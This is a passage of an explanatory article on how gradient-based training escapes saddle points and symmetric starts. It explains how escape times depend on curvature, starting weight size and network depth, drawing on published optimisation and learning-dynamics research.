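# How long neural networks take to leave a symmetric starting point, and how that wait sets when an ability appears

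## What is a saddle point, and why does training stall near one?

A plateau is a period of neural network training in which the error hardly changes. Some plateaus end abruptly, when after thousands of steps with little progress the error drops quickly and the network can do something it could not do before. Researchers call this sudden appearance of an ability "emergence". One explanation attributes both the wait and the sudden drop to the shape of the error surface around the starting point, particularly to saddle points, where the surface is level but rises in some directions and falls in others. A short calculation of how training leaves such a point gives a formula for the length of the wait.

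### Loss, gradient and curvature

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, for example the squared difference between output and correct answer, averaged over the training data. For given data the loss depends only on the weights, so one can picture it as a landscape: each position is one setting of all the weights, and the height there is the loss. The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of slopes of this landscape, one per weight. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves every weight a little way against its slope:

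new w = w − η·∇L(w),

where η is the step size, or learning rate.

Theorists usually work instead with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size η goes to zero. The weights then move continuously, according to dw/dt = −∇L(w), and one unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) use gradient flow in *The emergence of sparse attention* to study how one component of language models forms. They note that it leaves out the noise from training on random samples, the effects of large steps, and optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately.

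Gradient descent stops at any point where the gradient is zero. Identifying the kind of point requires the curvature of the loss, which is given by the Hessian, a square table of all the loss's second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the landscape, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. If every eigenvalue is positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, as on a mountain pass, and the point is a saddle. If some are zero, the Hessian may not be enough to classify the point. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give the example x⁴/4, which has a minimum at x = 0 even though its second derivative there is zero.

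Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that when a network has many weights, saddles are a bigger obstacle to training than poor local minima, the older worry. In a random function, the sign of each eigenvalue at a stationary point with high loss is something like a coin toss, so thousands of eigenvalues are extremely unlikely to all be positive, as a minimum requires. Real loss surfaces are not random functions, so they also located stationary points of a small network trained on shrunken images. As they expected, the points with higher loss had a larger share of negative eigenvalues. They also explained that gradient descent moves in the right direction near a saddle, but slowly, because its step along each direction is proportional to the curvature in that direction times the distance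 from the saddle, and both can be tiny.

### How long the escape takes

Take a loss with only two weights, x and y:

L = λ(x² − y²)/2.

With λ = 1 this is the textbook saddle. The Hessian has the eigenvalues λ and −λ, so λ is the size of the downhill curvature. Under gradient flow the two weights do not affect each other:

dx/dt = −λx, which gives x(t) = x0·exp(−λt)

dy/dt = λy, which gives y(t) = y0·exp(λt)

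Here x0 and y0 are the starting values. The first weight shrinks towards the saddle. The second grows in proportion to its own size, at the escape rate λ. Suppose the network counts as having left once y reaches a distance ρ. Setting y0·exp(λt) equal to ρ and solving for t gives the escape time:

t_esc = (1/λ)·ln(ρ/y0).

With λ = 0.01, y0 = 0.0001 and ρ = 1, the wait is about 921 units of time, or some 9,200 steps at a step size of 0.1. Halving λ doubles the wait to about 1,842. With λ kept at 0.01, starting a hundred times closer to the saddle adds only about 460 units. The wait is therefore inversely proportional to the escape rate, but depends only on the logarithm of the starting distance. The distance ρ that counts as "having left" matters even less, since doubling it adds just 69 units.

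The same numbers show why the process looks like nothing followed by a jump. Suppose x starts at zero, so that only y affects the loss:

| Time | y | Share of the total fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 230 | 0.001 | 0.0001% |
| 461 | 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 691 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 921 | 1 | 100% |

From the first row to the last, y grows tenfold every 230 units, and nothing new happens at time 691. But the fall in loss is proportional to y², so it grows at the rate 2λ, twice the rate of the weight itself. On an ordinary plot, a change from a millionth to a ten-thousandth is invisible, and half of the whole fall comes in the last 35 units. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* derives the same doubling for a network with many hidden units. On that network's plateau, the loss falls by a term that grows as exp(2ωt), where ω is the growth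 rate of the overlap between the trained network and its target.

In a real network, this growth must eventually stop. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) uses the function x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which looks like a standard saddle near the origin but has minima at y = 1 and y = −1. Starting near the origin, y grows exponentially while it is small, then slows and settles at one of the minima. The loss stays nearly flat at first, then drops and levels off permanently.

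Taking finite steps changes the escape time, but it stays logarithmic in the starting displacement. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, work through the loss x² − y² with a step size of 1/4, where each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. At that rate, y takes 23 steps to grow from 0.0001 to 1, compared with the equivalent of a little over 18 steps under gradient flow, and the gap closes as the steps get smaller. For saddles that are not exactly quadratic, Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2020), in *Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points*, derive an upper bound on the exit time that is also logarithmic. The bound holds if enough of the starting displacement lies along the downhill directions.

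If the starting point has no displacement along the downhill direction (y0 = 0), the formula gives an infinite wait, and gradient flow never leaves. Adding noise is enough to make it leave. *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium* (Bakhtin, 2018) refines a 1981 result of Kifer about a system that starts at an unstable resting point and receives weak random kicks of strength s. The exit time is (1/λ)·ln(1/s) plus a random amount whose spread stays bounded as the noise shrinks. In effect, the noise supplies the missing y0, with a typical size of s/√(2λ). If there are several downhill directions, the system leaves along the one with the largest λ. However, Bakhtin assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, and Lee and colleagues point out that the noise in ordinary training often is not.

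Lee and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough constant step, has zero probability of converging to a saddle with negative curvature. Their result doesn't limit how long gradient descent can take to escape one. Du and colleagues constructed a smooth function on which gradient descent passes d saddles in a row, getting closer to each one than to the last. Each escape therefore takes longer than the previous one by a constant factor, and the total time is exponential in d. Occasional small random perturbations reduce the total time to a polynomial in d.

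A single saddle usually causes a much shorter delay. If y0 is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance that the wait to reach distance 1 exceeds t is exp(−λt), so a wait longer than the example's 921 units would occur once in ten thousand starts. A long wait at one saddle therefore suggests that λ is small or that the chosen starting point was close to the saddle. Neural networks often start close to a saddle because their initial weights are usually small or evenly balanced, which makes them nearly symmetric, and symmetry is a common source of saddles.

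### Degenerate saddles and gentle slopes

All of this assumes that the Hessian at the saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue. Such a saddle is strict. At a degenerate saddle, which many papers call non-strict, no eigenvalue is negative and at least one is zero, so the way down shows only in higher-order terms. The simplest case replaces the square of y with a cube:

L = λ(x²/2 − y³/3), which gives dy/dt = λy².

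The growth rate of y relative to its size is now λy instead of λ, so it is close to zero where the network starts. The time from y0 to ρ is (1/λ)·(1/y0 − 1/ρ). With the numbers used above, that is about a million units, compared with 921 for the strict saddle, and starting a hundred times closer raises it to about a hundred million. A very small start now delays escape much more because the time grows roughly in proportion to 1/y0, not its logarithm. If y0 is negative, y slowly approaches the saddle and never gets past it. A random start can therefore end at a degenerate saddle with positive probability, which is why the guarantee of Lee and colleagues requires saddles to be strict.

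Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks*, trained a five-layer linear network to fit 100 random input-output pairs. Each layer of such a network only multiplies its input by a matrix. They started 10,000 runs near a strict saddle and another 10,000 near a degenerate one, each at a distance of about a tenth of the saddle's size. Adam left the strict saddles quickly, but near the degenerate ones it typically stayed on a long plateau that an observer could easily have mistaken for the end of training. The architecture, optimiser and relative size of the displacement were the same in both groups, which makes the comparison cleaner than most. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, note that a deep network with small starting weights begins near a degenerate saddle.

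A plateau does not prove that there is a saddle of either kind nearby. The gradient may simply be small. On a long even slope of steepness g, a weight needs a time ρ/g to cover the distance ρ, and the loss falls at a constant pace with no jump at the end. Add downhill curvature to the slope and the jump returns. The equation becomes dy/dt = g + λy, and from y = 0 its solution is

y(t) = (g/λ)·(exp(λt) − 1).

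This is how a weight moves when it starts a distance g/λ from a saddle behind it. With g = 0.000001 and λ = 0.01, that distance is 0.0001 and the wait is again about 921. The loss can therefore plateau and then drop even if training never reaches a point where the gradient is exactly zero.

In optimisation theory, a function has the strict saddle property if every point has a gradient above some fixed size, a curvature below some fixed negative value, or a local minimum close by (*Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, 2018). The attention model of Zucchet and colleagues starts with a small but nonzero gradient and a Hessian with one clearly negative eigenvalue, which they describe as being near an unstable fixed point.

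### Attention at the start of training

Attention is the central component of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. A Transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attention layer gives each token in the context a score, converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, and passes on the weighted average of the information the tokens carry. For T tokens with scores a_1 to a_T, softmax gives token i the weight exp(a_i) divided by the sum of exp(a_1) to exp(a_T), so the weights are positive and sum to one. At the start of training the scores are nearly equal, so each token has a weight of about 1/T. If one token in a context of 512 holds the answer, its weight starts at about 0.002, and its score must exceed the others by about 6.2 before its weight reaches one half. Until then, most of what the layer passes on is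 irrelevant, and the rest of the network has only a weak signal to learn from.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied such a phase in a small Transformer trained to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16, modulo 17. The model soon got the first output right, which only requires copying, and then the loss barely changed until it suddenly dropped. The share of attention on the numbers each sum needs rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run, and it was already rising between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was almost flat. The model's attention had no softmax, so softmax cannot be the whole cause of the delay. Escape from a saddle would produce this kind of gradual change during a plateau, but other mechanisms could too.

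If an ability appears only once the network has left a saddle point, then when it appears depends on the escape rate and on how far from the saddle the network started. In the two-weight example, both were given. In a real network, they must come from the data, the architecture and the starting weights. Which features of these affect when the ability appears, and by how much?

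## Why does a symmetric start hold a network back?

The hidden units in a layer of a neural network are interchangeable. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its incoming weights, adds them up, passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function, and sends the result on through an outgoing weight. If two units in a layer swap all their weights, the network still computes the same function, so the loss does not change. The loss landscape is therefore symmetric about the points where the two units have the same weights. A network that starts at one of these points keeps the two units identical under gradient descent, even when every good solution gives them different weights.

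### The symmetry argument

Let R be an operation that exchanges some weights or flips their signs, and suppose that L(Rw) = L(w) for every setting w of the weights. Differentiating both sides gives Rᵀ∇L(Rw) = ∇L(w), where Rᵀ is the transpose of R. Exchanges and sign flips preserve lengths, so Rᵀ undoes R, and therefore

∇L(Rw) = R∇L(w).

At a symmetric point, where Rw = w, the equation becomes ∇L(w) = R∇L(w), so the gradient has the same symmetry as the weights. A step from w to w − η∇L(w) therefore ends at another symmetric point, whatever the step size η. Every later step does too, and gradient flow also stays within the set of symmetric points.

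The proof works only if R preserves lengths. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, give a counterexample for an R that doesn't. The model (p − q)x has the same output if p becomes p + q and q becomes 2q. This change leaves every point with q = 0 unchanged, but training still moves q away from zero.

Training can move away from a symmetric point while staying within the symmetric set. For example, the two-weight loss L = λ(x² − y²)/2 is unchanged when y flips sign, so its symmetric set is the line y = 0. At x = 5, y = 0, the gradient is 5λ in the x direction, so gradient flow moves along the line towards the saddle at the origin. A symmetric start is stationary only if the gradient within the symmetric set is also zero.

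*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) states the property for all reflections, including sign flips and the exchange of two units. According to *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025), the gradient at a point on the mirror has no component across it, and the Hessian does not mix directions across the mirror with directions along it. The curvature across the mirror alone therefore determines whether a small departure from symmetry grows. If that curvature is positive, the network becomes more symmetric as it trains.

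### Three symmetric starts

The simplest symmetric start sets all weights to zero in a network whose output is a product of its layers. With two layers of one weight each, the output for input x is abx. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the output unchanged, and only the point a = b = 0 stays fixed under the flip. The gradient at that point must also be unchanged by the flip, so it is zero, and gradient descent does not move the weights.

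Larger networks behave the same way if the activation function is zero at zero, as it is for the common choices tanh, GELU and SiLU. Rawal and DeWeese assume this in their theory. The gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, and the gradient for the outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's output. If the outgoing weight and the output are both zero, both gradients are zero and none of these weights change. The logistic function equals 1/2 at zero, so the outgoing weights in a network that uses it usually start changing immediately. With three layers, the output abcx has no first- or second-order terms in the weights at the origin, which makes the saddle degenerate.

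Two identical hidden units usually have a nonzero gradient, but it is the same for both, so they move together and the network can learn only what a network with one fewer unit could learn. The loss can fall a long way before this limit matters. After that, the units would have to specialise in different parts of the task, but gradient descent keeps them identical.

Uniform attention over tokens is a weaker case still. Suppose an attention layer has one trainable score a_i per position, and the answer always sits at the same position. Differentiating the softmax gives

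∂L/∂a_i = s_i·(g_i − ḡ),

where s_i is the attention weight at position i, g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, and ḡ is the average of all the g's, weighted by attention. If every position were equally useful, all the g's would be equal and the gradient would be zero. But only one token carries the answer, so exchanging its score with another one changes the loss, and the symmetry argument does not apply to that exchange. If extra weight on the relevant token lowers the loss at a rate c and the other weights have no effect, the gradient for its score is −(c/T)(1 − 1/T). With T = 512 and c = 1, that is about −0.002. The gradient for each of the other scores is about 0.000004.

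So the network does start moving, but slowly. At first c is usually small as well, because the later layers have not yet learned to use the token. If the contents of the 511 irrelevant positions have the same statistics, those positions remain interchangeable and their scores stay equal under gradient flow on the average loss. Then only the difference between the relevant score and the others matters.

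### Two hidden units that must differ

A small example shows how long specialisation takes. Let the input x be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the correct output always be 2. The network has two hidden units with incoming weights u and v. A unit that receives z outputs z + z², and the network adds the two outputs. Since x² = 1, the total is (u + v)x + u² + v², and the average loss is

L = (u + v)²/2 + (u² + v² − 2)²/2.

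The loss is zero only if one weight is 1 and the other is −1, so that the parts depending on x cancel. Identical units cannot do this. Write m = (u + v)/2 for the common part of the weights and d = (u − v)/2 for half their difference. Under gradient flow,

dm/dt = m(2 − 4m² − 4d²)

dd/dt = 4d(1 − m² − d²)

Exchanging the units turns d into −d. The right side of the second equation has a factor of d, so if d starts at zero, it stays at zero. When training starts from u = v = 1, the common weight falls to about 0.71, the loss falls from 2 to 1.5, and training makes no further progress.

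A small initial difference between the units barely changes the first part of training. Once m² has settled near 1/2, the second equation becomes dd/dt ≈ 2d, and the difference grows as exp(2t). It reaches 0.1 after about 2.5 units of time if it started at a thousandth, 5.9 if it started at a millionth, and 12.8 if it started at 10⁻¹². Each tenfold reduction in the initial difference adds 1.15 units of time. The time to specialise follows the same logarithmic law as escape from the two-weight saddle, here with λ = 2. The sign of the initial difference alone determines which unit ends at 1 and which at −1.

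Noise can break exact equality between two units only if it affects them differently. Random sampling of the training data does not, because swapping the two units leaves the loss on each example unchanged, just as it does the average loss. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this on a network with 100 hidden units, two of which started out identical. They drew a new random input and target at every step and repeated the run with three different loss functions. The distance between the two units stayed below 10⁻⁵⁰ for all 2,000 steps.

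### Specialisation plateaus in the 1990s

Physicists studying neural networks found these plateaus in the 1990s in teacher-student models. The teacher is a fixed network that supplies the correct answers, and the student is a similar network that trains on them, seeing a fresh random example at each step. In *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, Biehl and Schwarze (1995) derived differential equations for how such training proceeds on average when the number of inputs is very large. For a student without hidden units, the error decays exponentially if the learning rate is small enough. For networks with a hidden layer, Biehl and Schwarze found additional effects, which they traced to symmetries.

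In the same year, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla solved the equations for a student with any number K of hidden units, all with outgoing weights fixed at one. They tracked the overlaps, or dot products, between the weight vectors of student and teacher units. In their main example, student and teacher each had three hidden units. The student's units started with random weight vectors of different lengths, so they were not identical. But each had almost no overlap with any teacher unit, so none began noticeably better suited than the others to learning any part of the task.

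Training quickly brought every student unit to about the same overlap with every teacher unit, and the error levelled off. In the limit of a small learning rate, the student vectors on this plateau are identical, and each points midway between the three teacher vectors. The tiny initial differences in overlap then grew until each student unit matched one teacher unit, and the error fell towards zero. A random start can therefore lead to nearly identical units if the units relate to the task in similar ways.

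Saad and Solla also calculated how fast the differences grow. With K hidden units in both networks and a small learning rate η, they grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time τ/η, where

τ = (π/2K)·(2K − 1)^(1/2)·(2K + 1)^(3/2).

Time here is the number of training examples divided by the number of inputs. For K = 3 and η = 0.1, the formula gives about 217 units, so each tenfold reduction in the initial differences lengthens the plateau by about 500 units.

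However, they drew the initial overlaps from between zero and 10⁻¹², which is an extremely symmetric start. Random weight vectors with N inputs have overlaps of about 1/√N, so overlaps of 10⁻¹² would require about 10²⁴ inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the overlaps would be about 0.01, and the same formula gives a plateau about 5,000 units shorter. Most of the long wait in their example therefore comes from the choice of start, although the slow growth rate comes from the task and the network.

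For large K, τ approaches 2πK, so the plateau lengthens in proportion to the number of units that must specialise. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) also reports a plateau length proportional to K when the student has more hidden units than the teacher. It attributes this to its output scaling, which effectively divides the learning rate by K. The error on the plateau does not depend on K. After the plateau, several student units can end up sharing one teacher unit.

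The task and the training method also affect the wait. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to break the symmetry when the teacher's units are more alike, probably because learning to distinguish them then reduces the student's error less. They found no plateau with natural gradient descent in the limit of a low learning rate. Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's output, rather than how much it changes the weights. Separating two nearly identical units barely changes the output, so this method takes much larger steps in that direction. The symmetry is the same for both methods, so symmetry alone does not determine how long a plateau lasts.

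With a fixed training set, specialisation also depends on the amount of data. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* uses equilibrium physics to calculate the typical state of such a student after training. As the training set grows past a critical size, specialisation sets in gradually in a student with two hidden units and abruptly in one with three or more. A student with too little data may therefore stay unspecialised however long it trains.

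### Redundant units and lines of critical points

The teacher-student results assume random inputs and a known target. In *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu and Amari (1999) found a geometric cause of plateaus that holds for any data and any of the usual loss functions. They started from a critical point of a small network, where the gradient of the loss is zero, and added one redundant unit.

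Suppose we replace a hidden unit in the small network, with outgoing weight ν, with two copies that have the same incoming weights and outgoing weights cν and (1 − c)ν. For any value of c, the copies together contribute exactly what the old unit did. Fukumizu and Amari proved that if the small network is at a critical point, the larger network is too, for every c. One critical point of the small network therefore becomes a line of critical points in the larger one, all with the same loss.

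They then asked which points on the line are minima and which are saddles, assuming that the small network was at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. The answer depends on a matrix that combines the remaining errors with the second derivative of the activation function:

- If the matrix has only positive eigenvalues, the points with c between 0 and 1 are local minima and the points outside that range are saddles.
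- If it has only negative eigenvalues, the two ranges change places.
- If it has eigenvalues of both signs, the whole line consists of saddles.

The symmetric point, c = 1/2, can therefore be a local minimum. A small difference between the copies then does not grow exponentially, so the logarithmic formula for the escape time does not apply. Fukumizu and Amari described how the network can instead escape by wandering. Training pulls it onto the stretch of minima, and the randomness of training on single examples moves it back and forth along the line, where the loss is flat, until it reaches the saddles. This wandering is slow, so the plateau can last a long time, and its length is hard to predict from the curvature at the start.

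Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) explain that the same redundancy makes the usual statistical theory of estimation errors fail at such points, along with standard criteria for choosing a model's size, such as AIC and BIC.

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, extended the classification to any number of copies. Splitting a unit at a saddle of the small network always gives saddles. Except in degenerate cases, splitting one at a local minimum gives either only saddles or a mix of saddles and minima. Widening a network therefore tends to create ways out of a bad minimum.

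Symmetry can also hold back a network that starts from random weights. In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024) trained a network with 50 hidden units on five data points, starting from random weights of about 0.000005. Before the weights grew noticeably, the incoming weights of most active units lined up along a few directions, so the units in each group acted like copies of one another. The loss left its first plateau at about epoch 42,000 and its second at about epoch 152,000, and each time the weights of grouped units grew from almost nothing. The third plateau was a local minimum; small random changes to the final weights never lowered the loss.

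### What the architecture alone can enforce

Fukumizu and Amari's lines of critical points change with the training set. Zhao and colleagues looked for sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves, whatever the data and the loss function, which they call structural invariant manifolds. One example is the set where two hidden units are identical, with equal incoming and outgoing weights. If only the incoming weights are equal, those weights receive different gradients and the units generally drift apart.

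Earlier work had shown that exchange symmetry confines training in this way. Zhao and colleagues proved that generic two-layer networks contain no architectural traps unrelated to symmetry. If the activation function resembles the logistic function, every structural invariant manifold comes from sets on which some units are identical. In a network with three logistic units, for instance, there are four such sets, one for each pair of equal units and one for all three being equal. If the activation function resembles tanh, which is an odd function, the manifolds can also come from sets on which units are exact opposites or entirely zero.

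"Generic" excludes some popular activation functions. The proof requires a smooth function given by a power series, so it does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero. It also does not cover GELU and SiLU, because they are zero at zero but not odd. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to every smooth activation function of this kind that is not a polynomial. They have no such complete list for deeper networks, although the same symmetries exist there and in Transformers. The theorem also does not rule out plateaus caused by particular data. For example, uniform attention with one relevant token is not a structural trap, but training can still be slow to leave it.

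A linear model whose outputs are weighted sums of fixed, independent functions has no such traps, even if all its weights start at zero. The traps arise when trainable parts are multiplied together or feed into one another.

A random start almost never falls exactly on a symmetric set, so the practical question is how long training stays near one. Zhao and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units whose initial weights differed by 0, 0.00001, 0.001 or 0.1. At 0.00001 and 0.001, the units stayed close together for much of the run. The delay helped here because the target needed only one unit, and the network had six weights but only four training examples. While its two units were nearly the same, the network behaved like one with three weights, and the runs that started with a difference of 0 or 0.00001 ended with very low error on new inputs.

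## How do depth and starting weight size set the wait?

The smallest network with a saddle at zero weights is the one with two weights and output abx. If the inputs have variance one and the correct output is s times the input, with s positive, the loss is

L = (s − ab)²/2.

The gradient is zero at a = b = 0. The curvature there is −s along the line a = b and +s along the line a = −b, so the origin is a strict saddle with escape rate s. The escape rate now comes from the data, because s is the strength of the relationship that the network has to learn.

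### The two-weight network

Under gradient flow the weights obey

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b gives the same right-hand side, so a² − b² never changes during training. The sum a + b grows at the relative rate s − ab, and the difference a − b shrinks at that rate. If a = b at the start, the two weights therefore stay equal as they grow. If a = −b at the start, the sum stays at zero and a obeys da/dt = −a(s + a²), so both weights decay to zero. Every other small start eventually leaves the saddle.

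For a = b, the product u = ab follows du/dt = 2u(s − u), the logistic equation that also describes a population with limited food. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, gave its solution for a start at u0:

u(t) = s·exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/u0).

This is an S-shaped curve, and smaller starting weights lengthen its early flat part without changing how long the steep rise takes. With s = 1 and both weights starting at 0.01, the product reaches 10% of its final value after 3.5 units of time and 90% after another 2.2. If both weights start at 0.0001, reaching 10% takes 8.1 units, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2.

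Solving for the time at which the product reaches half its final value gives, for small starting weights of size ε,

t_esc ≈ (1/s)·ln(√s/ε).

This is the saddle formula again, with λ = s and an exit distance of √s. For ε = 0.01, the time is 4.6 when s = 1 and 8.5 when s = 0.5.

Saxe and colleagues derived this equation from a larger network with many inputs and outputs and a hidden layer, but no activation function. They assumed that the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal variance. The singular value decomposition then splits the table of input-output correlations into components, each linking a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with some strength s. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, each component follows its own two-weight equation, independently of the others. The time to learn a component is therefore proportional to 1/s times a logarithm of the starting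 size, so the network learns strong components before weak ones.

Real starting weights do not line up this way. To see whether that matters, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. The formula came close to the learning curves of linear networks with small random starting weights, and of networks with tanh hidden units. They cautioned that the match for tanh networks probably depends on the problem.

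### More small weights in a row

Now let the signal pass through r small weights, all starting at ε, and then through other weights whose product κ is of ordinary size and hardly moves. The output is κwʳx, where w is the common value of the small weights. For an input of variance one, write Γ for the average product of target and input, which was s in the two-weight network. The gradient for any one small weight contains the product of all the others, so

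dw/dt = κ(Γ − κwʳ)·w^(r−1).

While w is small, the term κwʳ is negligible and the equation becomes

dw/dt = κΓ·w^(r−1).

The time from ε to an exit size ρ then depends on r:

- For r = 1, it is (ρ − ε)/(κΓ).
- For r = 2, it is ln(ρ/ε)/(κΓ).
- For r of 3 or more, it is (ε^−(r−2) − ρ^−(r−2)) / ((r − 2)κΓ).

With an exit size of 0.1, the waits in units of 1/(κΓ) are:

| Small weights in a row | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.001 |
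|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | about 500,000 |

Making the starting weights ten times smaller doubles the wait in the second row, but multiplies it by 11 in the third and by about 100 in the fourth.

The reason is that w grows at a relative rate of κΓ·w^(r−2). With two small weights, this rate is constant, so every doubling takes equally long. With three, it is proportional to w, which makes the saddle degenerate and gives the same equation as the cubic example in the first section. The early doublings are then by far the slowest. For a tiny start, the first doubling takes about half of the wait when r = 3 and three quarters of it when r = 4. The exit size hardly matters in these cases, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds only 9 units to the 990 in the table.

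With one small weight, there is no saddle nearby, so the weight receives a full-sized gradient from the first step and grows at a steady pace. The same happens in the two-weight network if a starts at 1 and b at 0.001. Since a² − b² cannot change, a stays close to 1 or above it, and b starts growing at once. The wait therefore depends on how many factors of the product are small, and a single small factor causes no wait.

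### Depth at a fixed starting output

In the table, each weight starts at the same size whatever the depth, and deep networks seem to train very slowly. Saxe and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion because they compared networks of different depth that all started with the same end-to-end product u0. If u0 is 0.001, each weight must start at about 0.03 in a network with two weights, 0.5 with ten, and 0.93 with a hundred, so the deepest network's weights are hardly small.

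For L equal weights the product obeys

du/dt = L·u^(2−2/L)·(s − u).

As the depth L grows, the exponent approaches 2 and the growth rate gains a factor of L. In continuous time, very deep networks would therefore learn almost instantly. In practice, the largest stable step size falls roughly as 1/L, which cancels the factor of L. A finite extra delay remains, roughly proportional to 1/u0, however deep the network is.

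Saxe and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using linear networks with 3 to 100 layers (counting input and output) and 1,000 units per hidden layer. At each depth they tried twenty learning rates and kept the fastest. When the weights were aligned as in the theory and u0 was 0.001, training time levelled off as depth increased. With ordinary random weights, scaled so that signals keep their average size, training time kept growing with depth. A product of many such random matrices amplifies a few directions strongly and shrinks most of the others almost to nothing, so most components still start with a tiny u0. Random orthogonal matrices, which don't change lengths, removed the slowdown.

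### Random starts and the width of the network

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) showed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that the depth law does not need aligned or equal weights. They drew all the weights of an L-layer linear network at random, multiplied them by ε, and let ε go to zero. The escape time is of order ln(1/ε) for two layers and ε^−(L−2) for more, for any smooth convex cost, not only squared error. For more than three layers, they could guarantee escape only with a probability of at least one half, because a random start might get stuck at a degenerate saddle, though they conjectured that this practically never happens.

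They also worked out when a random start counts as small. Suppose each hidden layer has n units and the weights have variance n^−γ. As the network gets wider, the start moves closer to a saddle if γ is above 1, but away from all saddles and towards a global minimum if γ is below 1. In their runs with four-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, plateaus grew longer with width when γ was above 1 and disappeared when it was below 1. When γ was exactly 1, the plateaus remained and were about the same length at widths 100 and 1,000.

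The size of a single weight is a poor guide to how close a network starts to the saddle. A random n × n matrix with weights of typical size σ multiplies the length of its input by about σ√n, which is the layer's gain. With 1,000 units per layer, even weights of 0.075 give a gain of about 2.4, which puts the network far from the saddle. Weights of 0.001 give a gain of about 0.03. In a wide network, the ε in the depth law is this gain.

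ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, is not smooth at zero, but a scaling argument still applies. If the weights in all L layers are small, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. Near the origin, the part of the loss that depends on the weights therefore also scales as c^L, and the gradient scales as c^(L−1). Halving all the weights makes any given relative change take 2^(L−2) times as long. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, used this scaling to derive a lower bound on the escape time, measured from the moment the weights line up with an escape direction. The bound is logarithmic in the starting size for two layers and scales as the starting size to the power −(L−2) for more.

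### The critical-depth law

In all these results every layer starts small, or the network is a simple chain. Rawal and DeWeese proved a version for deep nonlinear networks in which only the first r layers start with a gain of about ε and the rest have ordinary gains. They call r the critical depth. The network has a single output, and its activation function is smooth, zero at zero and rising there. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the escape time is

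- of order 1/Γ for r = 1,
- of order (1/Γ)·ln(1/ε) for r = 2,
- of order (1/Γ)·ε^−(r−2) for r of 3 or more.

These are the three cases of the chain. The total depth, the width and the choice of activation function affect only the constant factor.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the chain calculation relies on balance. In a linear network, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers stays constant, just as a² − b² does, so small layers that start at similar sizes grow together. An activation function disturbs this. Scaling up the weights before it multiplies what goes into the function, while scaling up the weights after it multiplies what comes out. For a function σ, Rawal and DeWeese proved that the imbalance changes at a rate governed by

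φ(z) = z·σ′(z) − σ(z),

where z is the input to a hidden unit. This quantity is zero for a linear function, and their identity holds for any differentiable loss. For tanh it is about −(2/3)z³ near zero. At z = 0.1 that is −0.0007, compared with an output of about 0.1. Signals near the saddle are tiny, so the balance is almost exact, and Rawal and DeWeese showed that the errors stay small until the network has escaped. A matrix version of the identity also controls the directions in which the layers grow.

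The rest of the proof follows two quantities. Let Y be the squared gain of the first layer along the direction in which the inputs carry the signal, and let M measure how well the network's output matches the linear part of the target. When the inputs vary equally in all directions,

dY/dt ≈ 2ΓM

dM/dt ≥ cΓ·Y^(r−1)

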